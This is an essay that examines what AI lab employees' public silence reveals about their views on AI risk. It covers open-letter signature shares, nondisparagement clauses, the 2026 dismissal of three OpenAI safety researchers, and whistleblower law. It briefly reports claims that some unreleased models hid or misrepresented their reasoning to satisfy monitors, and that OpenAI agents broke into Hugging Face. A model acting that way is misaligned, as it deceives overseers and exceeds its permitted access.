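thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks its wording was a sensible compromise because people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, called it "softpedaling". He objected that the letter opens by saying a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. Both men may be right. The letter probably attracted more signatures because it was vague, and for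 the same reason each signature says less about the signer's risk view.

### How many of the staff signed?

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the first-day signature count. The programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324, and by September KEYT put the number at nearly 1,400. That is a lot of signatures for an open letter, but the labs are also large. On the day the letter came out, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with each company's headcount on LinkedIn, and thezvi quotes his results.

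| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

The shares are approximate because some staff have no LinkedIn profile and others may not have updated theirs since leaving. The Google figure is probably too high for DeepMind alone, because the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as a security officer at its cloud business. Better data would probably still show that only a small share of staff signed. Even if all of the nearly 1,400 eventual signers had worked at these three companies, they would have made up only about 5% of the staff.

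Not signing is also a kind of silence, so it doesn't show that the other 95% are unworried. Many of them may not have seen the letter, may avoid open letters, or may have thought this one too weak. If a third of staff were worried, and 8% of them and 2% of the rest signed, the total would be 4%, about what Trask found. On these figures, a signature raises the chance that a person is worried from 33% to 67%, but the lack of one lowers it only to 32%.

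The signers aren't a representative sample of their colleagues either. thezvi notes that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed, and that the organisers seem to have focused on senior staff. The list therefore shows that concern about the pace of AI is common among prominent researchers at these companies, but finding out how common it is among all staff would take a survey of a random sample.

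Of the first 1,134 signers, 267 (about 24%) did not give their names in public. The letter criticised no company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. These signers may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their managers. Whatever their reason, they supported the letter but were unwilling to be publicly identified, even though their chief executive may have shared their view.

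### Public caution and private fear

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, mild public statements about risk can mislead outsiders, just as silence can.

Some evidence suggests that employees who stay silent in public may still be worried about AI risk. After Jacob resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a public statement by Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, that more senior employees were generally more concerned. It also reports that Axios reporters spoke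 to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked".

But Coxon named nobody, and he had worked at Anthropic for only four months. People also tend to confide fears to colleagues who they think share them, so someone worried enough to resign would hear more of these fears than most. The members of the group chat may have been similarly worried. The evidence makes it plausible that some senior staff are more frightened than they sound in interviews, but it does not show that most are.

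Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". So he was apparently not hinting at a scandal that his confidentiality agreement prevented him from describing. An outsider could have made the same argument about competition, but Coxon, as an insider, could also report what his colleagues believe.

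*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in Axios on 24 November 2026, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources also said that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

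OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can be dangerous even if the company never releases it, and that Anthropic might slow its work even if that hurt the company.

Two dozen people would be about 0.2% of the roughly 16,000 employees LinkedIn listed at the two companies in July, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Reporters also hear mostly from people who want to talk. The article is good evidence that these worries exist inside both companies and that staff disagree about them, but "many employees" is the sources' own estimate.

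The article names none of these employees. Hubinger, Marks and Kirsch had used their own names when they said that AI could kill everyone, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had used hers when she said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Mills's unnamed sources described unreleased models and accused executives of being out of touch, the kinds of statement that confidentiality agreements and nondisparagement clauses forbid. These clauses may not be why the sources stayed anonymous, since an employee without one might also hesitate to accuse her managers under her own name. But the pattern suggests that lab staff now share their views on risk with outsiders much more freely than they criticize the labs.

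### Could the warnings be good for business?

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. Axios reports that critics accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of trying to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Both companies were preparing to go public when Coxon resigned. If staff would warn about AI whether or not they believed it was dangerous, their warnings would not be evidence of their views on risk.

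The objection partly applies to "Pacing the Frontier". An Anthropic employee risked little by signing when the chief executive had signed too, and Anthropic had by far the highest share of signers. Some of those signers may have wanted to support their company more than they wanted to slow AI. One OpenAI signer, Joseph Krisciunas, called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. If the objection holds, a signature is weaker evidence of worry than the figures above imply.

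Hubinger's reply is harder to explain as marketing. A company about to sell shares might like investors to hear that its technology is immensely powerful, but it is unlikely to want them to hear that it has no plan for controlling that technology. The group chat is also hard to explain this way, because its members were writing to one another and not to customers.

Coxon said that his post was not "a marketing stunt" and that he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, and he left after four, so he gave all of it up. He still holds equity in OpenAI and could profit if frightening talk raises the value of every AI company. But he accused OpenAI by name of acting irresponsibly, even though his finances gave him more reason to spare the company than to attack it. That makes his sincerity more credible, but it does not show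 whether he is right about the danger.

Investors also showed little sign of welcoming the November warnings. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price on the day the Axios article appeared. Share prices move for many reasons, so one morning's trading is only slight evidence.

Even if the sceptics are right that labs profit from talk of catastrophe, staff members' silence about their employer would not show what they think about AI risk. A lab in that position would have no reason to stop its staff from talking about catastrophe, but it would have good reason to stop them from calling the lab careless. Outsiders would then hear many warnings about AI and little criticism of the company, whatever its staff thought of either.

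## What else keeps staff quiet, and how much do the clauses explain?

Most people who think badly of an employer never say so in public, and most of them never promised to stay quiet. A gag clause could be enough on its own to keep someone silent, but an outsider who learns that a silent person signed one still doesn't know whether that person would have spoken without it.

### What each explanation predicts

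The possible causes of an employee's silence lead to different behaviour elsewhere, which gives outsiders some chance of telling them apart.

| Reason for silence | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| No serious concerns | She says the same in private and in anonymous surveys |
| Nondisparagement clause | She talks freely about other labs and about AI risk, and avoids her old employer until it releases her |
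| Confidentiality agreement | She criticises in general terms and gives no details |
| Equity that criticism could devalue | She speaks more freely once she has sold it |
| Fear of retaliation | She speaks anonymously, or after leaving the industry |
| Loyalty | She complains to managers and friends but not to outsiders |
| Hope of influence from inside | She argues internally, and goes public if she gives up |
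| Wish to appear neutral | She neither criticises nor praises any lab |
| Belief that colleagues disagree | She waits until a few others speak, then joins them |

A single case often fits several rows. Someone who writes harshly about Google and never mentions OpenAI, where she used to work, is clearly not trying to look neutral. But an old clause, unsold equity or affection for her former team could each explain her silence about OpenAI. The timing of her first criticism can help identify the reason. The main obstacle was probably the clause if she speaks up a week after OpenAI releases her from it, or the money if she does so a week after selling her shares.

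Equity can discourage criticism even if the company never threatens to take it, because criticism might make it worth less. This motive is fairly weak for any one person. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign at nearly $2 million. Suppose an employee with $2 million in equity published a criticism that took 1% off the company's value. She would lose $20,000, compared with the full $2 million if the company cancelled her equity. But ten thousand colleagues with similar holdings would together lose $200 million, and some of them would blame her, so the fall in value may hurt her standing with colleagues more than her finances.

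The hope of influencing a lab from inside mostly affects people who still work there. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a cycle at technology companies in which executives prioritize an ethics or safety team for a while, then lose interest as commercial incentives take over, and gradually cut its funding. Some of the team's more idealistic members then talk to a reporter or publish an open letter. On this account, a lab can look calm from outside while its staff argue fiercely inside, because they keep the argument internal while they still expect to win.

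A lab can also control what its researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. He described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one critic's account, but if it is accurate, a researcher could have written down her concerns in full and still looked silent to outsiders.

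### Preference falsification

In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran (1995) uses the term preference falsification for when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. An employee who thinks her lab is reckless may nod along in meetings because everyone else seems content. Her colleagues see her nodding and assume that she is content too. Everyone on a team can then have the same worry while believing that no one else does.

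Kuran uses thresholds to explain why such a silence can last for years and then end in days. Suppose ten researchers all privately think their lab is reckless, and each will say so once enough of the others have. One will speak regardless. Two will speak after two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten respectively. The first researcher speaks, and the other nine stay quiet. Now suppose one of the two who needed two colleagues needs only one. She speaks after the first researcher, then the person who needs two speaks, then the person who needs three, and so on until nine of the ten have spoken. Their private opinions are the same in both cases, but an outsider counting critics would find one in the first case and nine in the second.

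The events of 2026 only partly fit this pattern. Evan Hubinger and other Anthropic staff publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon soon after he resigned, as one would expect if they had been waiting for someone to go first. But messages in the Anthropic staff chat suggest that its members already knew they agreed. Preference falsification may matter more between teams than within them, since a safety researcher who knows what her friends think may still have little idea what the ten thousand people outside her circle think.

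### Barnes and Hilton on the OpenAI clause

In the 2024 forum discussion of OpenAI's exit agreement, Beth Barnes, the METR research lead who had signed it, wrote that many researchers and lab employees, herself included, had felt unable to share their honest criticisms of labs beyond a few trusted people. In her experience, nondisparagement clauses were not among the three most important reasons.

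Barnes put confidentiality agreements first. An employee who criticises a lab over something she saw there already risks breaking her confidentiality agreement, so Barnes thought the nondisparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information. This slightly understates the clause's effect, because it also stops a former employee from saying "I no longer trust the people running that lab", which reveals no facts. A well-placed insider's judgment can be valuable to outsiders even if she can't give her reasons.

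She next listed the informal powers that labs have over people who work with them. A lab might be a bit less willing to collaborate on research with a critic, or might apply its confidentiality rules to the critic more strictly. It might make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, or lie to other employees about the critic's conduct. The last item on her list was a general wish to be a researcher or neutral expert rather than a campaigner.

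The last two pressures were probably unusually strong for Barnes, because METR tests the labs' models and needs their cooperation, and its findings carry more weight if it seems impartial. Someone who had left the field to teach would need the labs' goodwill less. Barnes had sold her OpenAI equity the year before, to avoid a real or perceived conflict of interest. Someone who still held millions of dollars in equity might have ranked the clause first.

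Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, had been under the agreement until shortly before the discussion. He disagreed with the original forum post about a passage that forbade interference with OpenAI's relationships with staff, investors and suppliers. The post took this to ban almost anything that might make the company less valuable. Hilton argued that it was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships, for example by luring away an investor. The people who wrote the post weren't sure he was wrong, and said they would change it if he persuaded them.

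The disagreement matters most for former employees who now work in government. Suppose one of them recommends a safety rule that would delay OpenAI by a year. She has arguably broken her agreement on the broad reading, but not on Hilton's. Her boss would want to know which reading she had in mind when she made the recommendation.

Hilton thought OpenAI had acted very inappropriately, but he doubted that the clause had silenced as many people as it covered. Enforcing it would have looked terrible for OpenAI, so its effect depended mainly on how constrained each signer felt, and some may never have noticed it. People in policy or safety testing also did not want to seem partisan by attacking a company. Hilton noted that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

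Another commenter replied that nobody could verify how constrained these people had felt, because someone obeying the clause would say nothing bad about OpenAI. A third suggested looking for a person in a position of trust who had to judge OpenAI, said something bland, and turned out to have known of something bad that the nondisparagement clause, not her confidentiality agreement, stopped her from mentioning. This standard is fair for accusing an individual but too strict for estimating how much silence the clause caused overall, because such evidence would rarely come to light even if the clause had silenced hundreds of people.

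Barnes and Hilton are not typical of those who signed, because both were willing to discuss the agreement under their own names. Signers who feared it more would have been less likely to join the discussion, so these accounts probably understate the clause's effect.

### Studies of silence in other workplaces

Employees often keep concerns to themselves even when no contract requires it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason, given by about 30%, was fear of a negative label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer". Fear of damaging a relationship came next. A quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and slightly fewer feared retaliation or punishment.

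The sample is small, and the 85% counts anyone who stayed silent even once in their working life, so it doesn't measure how many concerns go unspoken. The study is also about speaking to a boss. Publishing a criticism is a much bigger step, which should make silence more common, though people who have already left no longer have a boss to upset. The reasons for silence probably carry over to AI labs better than the percentages do. As in Barnes's ranking, informal social consequences deterred people more often than punishment did.

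Contracts can add to this reluctance even when no court would uphold them. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to study noncompete clauses, which forbid people from joining a rival. Workers with these clauses moved to competitors less often, even in states that do not enforce them. The clauses had no detectable effect on how hard people looked for work or how many offers they received, but people with noncompetes often cited them as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Workers who thought a lawsuit or enforcement was likely turned down such offers more often, while the clause made no difference among those without that fear.

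Because this was a survey, not an experiment, workers who sign noncompetes may differ from others in ways that also keep them in their jobs. The finding still matters for AI labs because Barnes later received legal advice that OpenAI's whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. If lab staff behave like the surveyed workers, a legally weak gag clause could silence people who think it is strong but have little effect on people like Barnes who never expected OpenAI to sue. Lab employees can afford a lawyer more easily than most workers, but they also had more to lose if the lawyer was wrong, and OpenAI gave some of them only a week to find one.

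Sockin and colleagues found that Glassdoor ratings fell by about 5% after three states narrowed nondisclosure agreements, which is the closest thing to a measurement of what happens when gag clauses weaken. The agreements had therefore been keeping some criticism out of reviews, but most reviews would have looked much the same without them. For AI labs the figure could be too low, because those laws protected only speech about unlawful conduct. It could also be too high, because Glassdoor reviews are quick and anonymous, while a researcher who publicly criticises a lab may have to defend what she said for years.

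### Removing one cause when others remain

These findings suggest that a nondisparagement clause can be a strong restraint even if few more people would speak without it. Suppose 100 former employees all have serious criticisms of a lab. Confidentiality alone would keep 50% of them quiet, informal pressure 50%, a wish to look neutral 40%, and a nondisparagement clause 80%, with each cause acting independently. Then 3 of the 100 would speak (100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2), compared with 15 if there were no clause.

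A critic of the lab could correctly say that the clause had suppressed four-fifths of the public criticism, and a defender could correctly say that 85 of the 100 would have kept quiet anyway, because they would be answering different questions. The disagreement about how much OpenAI's clause mattered is partly of this kind. Barnes and Hilton were mostly discussing what would have happened without the clause, while people alarmed by it were mostly discussing what it could prevent.

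The percentages are invented, and in practice the causes overlap, since a person who fears retaliation will also tend to read a contract cautiously. But the example gives a better sense of how to treat silence from people known to be free of gag clauses. If half of all former employees had serious criticisms, 7.5% of the whole group would speak out once the clause was gone. Fifty silences would then favour the view that serious criticisms are rare by about 49 to 1, compared with 194 to 1 if 10% would have spoken. That is still strong evidence, provided nothing else keeps all fifty quiet at once.

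### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, to which Wang contributed, on the value of being able to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They had since been urging OpenAI not to adopt designs that would make this reasoning harder to see. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July, Korbak was its main technical contact at OpenAI.

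The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began investigating a leak. Its security staff called in several people, including these three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, had received company secrets and passed them on. They found on some of the phones that the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

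The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say that it gave them reasons only verbally, and that the reasons did not make sense. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details, and that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI told Balesni he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety leadership says he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

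Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had needed that access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

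OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, staff held highly critical debates about safety every day, and the company was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the researchers that the industry should keep its models open to monitoring. OpenAI also told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

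OpenAI had a plausible reason to investigate. Any lab would try to protect the design of its best model. Even when Anthropic gave METR's people employee-like access that autumn, it did not allow its staff to share model architectures with them. OpenAI had also let all three argue their case internally for months. But it has published no evidence that any of them leaked anything, and its comment about Wang's email access makes it hard to tell what it thinks she did wrong.

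The disappearing messages prove little. Someone hiding a leak would have an empty chat history, but so would someone following what Korbak called a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. A leaker has more reason to delete messages, so using the setting is some evidence of guilt, but not much if many innocent engineers use it too. OpenAI's refusal to give details is equally ambiguous, because companies keep quiet about dismissals whether their case is strong or weak, partly for fear of being sued.

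Earlier dismissals at OpenAI are weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the 2024 dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. But a firm with about ten thousand staff dismisses many people over three years, and some of them will have raised safety concerns. Showing a pattern would require figures on whether OpenAI is more likely to dismiss people who raise concerns than similar people who don't, and nobody outside the company has them.

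### What could colleagues infer?

A remaining employee can believe that OpenAI is probably telling the truth and still decide to keep quiet. Suppose she is considering telling an outside auditor about a problem. She thinks there is a one-in-three chance that OpenAI was punishing outspokenness, in which case talking to the auditor would carry a 10% risk of dismissal. Otherwise the risk is 1%. Her overall risk is therefore 4%, and if dismissal would cost her $1 million in unvested equity, the expected cost of the conversation is $40,000.

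The lack of a clear explanation makes this worse. If OpenAI had said exactly which message broke which rule, staff could avoid repeating it and otherwise carry on as before. Without that, a cautious person might avoid Signal, outside researchers and arguments about monitorability, because any of these could have been the reason for the firings. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni as partly wishing that the explanation was only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". Even if that was the explanation, his former colleagues would have much the same reason to be careful.

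Korbak told the Journal that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, and frightened colleagues would be more likely than others to contact him. OpenAI promised the same week to bring in more outside assessors, but the dismissals are unlikely to have made staff more willing to talk to them.

A well-publicised dismissal can affect everyone at the company together, whereas private loyalty or a wish to look neutral varies from person to person. The dismissal therefore weakens the evidence from silence just as a gag clause signed by everyone does. In the earlier example, the silence of fifty people favoured the comforting view by 49 to 1. If there is a 30% chance that fear of dismissal is keeping all fifty quiet, the odds drop to about 3 to 1, even if none of them has signed a promise not to criticise.

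### What whistleblower law covers

Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues note that these laws did not help the 13 people behind the June 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements, because the risks they feared were not illegal. Newer laws offer somewhat broader protection.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. Their employers can't use a contract to stop them from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting one, even if the danger isn't illegal. These employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may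 not qualify. It also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act, which excludes reports to the press or to an outside auditor such as METR.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act. These rules override gag clauses and sometimes protect people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report. They cover only work-related reports of breaches of EU law, so they offer little to a researcher in San Francisco who complains that her lab is moving too fast. Section 43J gives staff in Britain separate protection with similar gaps.

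The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors across the United States who report security lapses, breaches of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, argues in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that severance and nondisclosure agreements currently discourage such reports. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

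Even if the bill passed, it would not protect employees who voice many of the concerns that outsiders most want to hear. An employee who thinks her lab's whole strategy is a bad bet has no specific danger to report, and she may want to tell the public instead of an official. Employees who lost their jobs for speaking up would also still struggle to prove it when the company gave another reason. No whistleblower law can easily prevent the milder penalties that Barnes described, such as a lab quietly losing interest in working with someone who has criticised it.

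## What did people say once they were released, refused to sign or testified?

In May 2024 OpenAI lifted one gag clause for hundreds of former staff within days, which comes close to an experiment on why people who leave AI labs stay quiet. Lifting the clause should have produced a good deal of criticism if gag clauses were the main thing keeping them quiet, and changed almost nothing if they had little to criticise.

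A burst of criticism once people were free to speak would be hard to explain unless they had been holding it back. Continued silence would be weaker evidence that they had no criticisms, because someone with several reasons to keep quiet may stay quiet after one of them is removed. In the earlier example of 100 former employees with serious criticisms, 85 said nothing even without a clause.

### Who reported a release?

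Soon after OpenAI emailed former staff, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreement. Only five had publicly reported being released, and a total of seven had said publicly that they were not subject to the terms. According to the post, OpenAI had probably not sent the emails to everyone.

That was an argument from silence, and it was probably wrong. Kelsey Piper replied that she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the releases, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. If OpenAI had released only half of the signers, the chance that six signers picked at random had all been released would be about 1 in 64. Piper's contacts were not a random sample, since they were willing to talk to a reporter, but OpenAI would have had the most reason to keep restricting such people. Apart from people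 with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and had not received an email. Those who had signed earlier did not always get an email but could get a release by asking.

So hundreds of people had probably received a release, and about 1% of them had said so in public. The count dates from the first days, but the rate is still strikingly low given that announcing a release reveals no secret and criticises nobody. If so few people announced a release, it is unreasonable to expect a large share of them to publicly attack their old employer.

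Jacob Hilton, whom OpenAI had released, suggested several reasons why former staff had stayed quiet. He thought some legal doubt remained and OpenAI could still retaliate in other ways. Some people were taking time to decide what to say, and most did not want to be publicly linked to a controversy. Most also did not want to disparage OpenAI, so the release did not seem important to them. Another commenter found this unconvincing for people who now worked in AI policy or safety testing. A promise not to criticise OpenAI would arguably disqualify them from such jobs if it were still in force, so they had good reason to announce that they were free of it. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released these people too, if they had ever signed.

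OpenAI did not send everyone the same email, which gave cautious readers a reason to keep quiet. In one version, which a commenter quoted, the company said it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which would cover the duty to keep the terms secret. The former employee from 2017 who thought he was still forbidden to mention the clause had received a narrower email, in which OpenAI released him from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" but did not mention secrecy. He concluded that the wording depended on whether a person had left before OpenAI gave its staff equity. But Beth Barnes had held equity, and her email also covered only those two provisions in her exit agreement.

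Neither wording is entirely safe to rely on. A company that does not intend to enforce a contract can change its mind, and a release from two provisions leaves the others in force. Barnes also noticed that the original agreement could be changed only by a document signed by both sides, so she was unsure of the email's legal status. These doubts probably would not have stopped someone who wanted to criticise OpenAI, but they could have been enough to keep an undecided person from speaking.

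### What the released staff said

After Barnes and Hilton were released from the agreement, they mainly discussed the agreement itself and revealed no scandal. Both doubted that the agreement had been the main reason people stayed silent.

William Saunders moved more visibly from silence to public criticism. He had worked on the team that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led, and he resigned in February 2024. He announced his resignation on LessWrong with a short account of his work but no reason for leaving, and he answered "no comment" when someone asked for one. On 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI's memo to former staff, he signed a public letter about the suppression of criticism at AI companies. He also warned that OpenAI was in a "reckless" race for dominance, according to Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition* (2025).

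If Saunders had signed the exit agreement, as most people with vested equity did, he behaved as one would expect of someone the clause had silenced. But in the same weeks as the release, Piper's articles had made OpenAI's treatment of departing staff international news, and some of Saunders's former colleagues had organised a letter that he could sign with them. Either of these might have led him to speak even if the clause had still been in force.

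Leike spoke out within a week of resigning, without waiting for a release and despite the threat to his equity. At first he said only "I resigned", but on 17 May Fortune (2024) reported a series of posts in which he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time. He may not have signed the exit papers yet, since the company's founding contract gave him 60 days, or he may have decided to refuse. He was one of the world's best-known safety researchers and could expect other labs to want him, so his boldness is little evidence of what a junior engineer would have dared to say.

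### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, expecting to lose equity that made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If that equity was worth nearly $2 million, the family would have had about $350,000 left.

Refusing to sign preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but he still couldn't reveal inside information because he had promised confidentiality when he joined. He wrote at the time that he was not yet sure what he would want to say, and that he was "a bit scared of media attention". He seems to have given up the money so that he could speak later if he needed to, rather than because he had an exposé ready. In May OpenAI promised not to cancel the units of people who hadn't signed, so he probably kept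 his, but he could not have known that in April.

He soon began to speak, telling the New York Times in June that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI. Platformer noted that he made only one specific complaint in that article, which was that some staff thought Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into its Bing search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. In August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This was one former employee's estimate. Staff can resign without breaking a gag clause, and several of those who left may have thought OpenAI careless but shown it only by resigning, though others may have had better offers.

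*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* identified Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger as free of the non-disparagement clause. At least two of them, Kokotajlo and Krueger, went on to criticise OpenAI publicly, while far fewer than half of the other former staff did. Most of that gap could exist even if the clause itself had no effect, because people who expect to criticise a company have the most reason to refuse such a promise, while people with no complaints have little reason to give up the money.

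### The "Right to Warn" letter

Saunders and 12 others signed the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They warned of risks ranging from entrenched inequality to the loss of control of AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that, without effective government oversight, staff were among the few people who could hold AI companies accountable, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so.

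They asked the companies to commit to four principles. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. It should create a verifiably anonymous way for staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. It should let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

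OpenAI had just conceded part of the first principle, but the signers wanted protection for "any vested economic benefit". That would presumably stop a company from barring a critic from selling shares, which OpenAI could still do. The fourth principle went much further, because it would sometimes let staff break a confidentiality agreement to warn the public. The signers accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it first.

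Who gave their names is as informative as what they wrote.

| Signer's connection | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current or former Google DeepMind staff | 2 | 0 |

If anonymity had nothing to do with still working at OpenAI, there would be about a 5% chance that all four current employees were among the company's six anonymous signers. So they probably had a reason to withhold their names that most former staff lacked. The obvious candidates are their jobs and unvested equity, not the exit agreement, which none of them had yet faced. The two anonymous former employees are harder to explain, because OpenAI had presumably released them by then, unless they had mutual clauses.

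Four people were also a very small part of a company that had employed about 770 the previous November. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers, so the letter probably reached his friends and other safety researchers first. The letter shows that some staff had these concerns, but not how common they were.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed the letter under his own name. The public did not yet know that he had signed a concealed clause at Anthropic, his previous employer, and he may still have been bound by it when he signed this letter against such clauses. A reader who felt reassured because nobody on the list complained about Anthropic would have been making the common mistake of treating silence as a lack of concern.

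Platformer complained that the letter's charges felt thin, but acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why. We can't tell from the letter whether they do, because the signers would have had to write in general terms whether or not they had damaging inside information. Sworn evidence is more useful because a court can require people to be specific.

### The 2025 court brief

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company and Sam Altman for allegedly betraying its nonprofit mission. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the judge to consider an amicus brief, a submission from people who are not parties to a case. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) reports their main argument, which was that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" by agreeing to give up control of OpenAI.

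In *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, Goldman (2025) lists the twelve and notes that most had worked in AI safety, alignment or policy. Four of them (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had signed the June 2024 letter, and Krueger had already called on OpenAI to be more accountable, so the brief added at most seven new critics. Joining the brief also took less courage than writing alone, because they acted as a group and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the papers for them.

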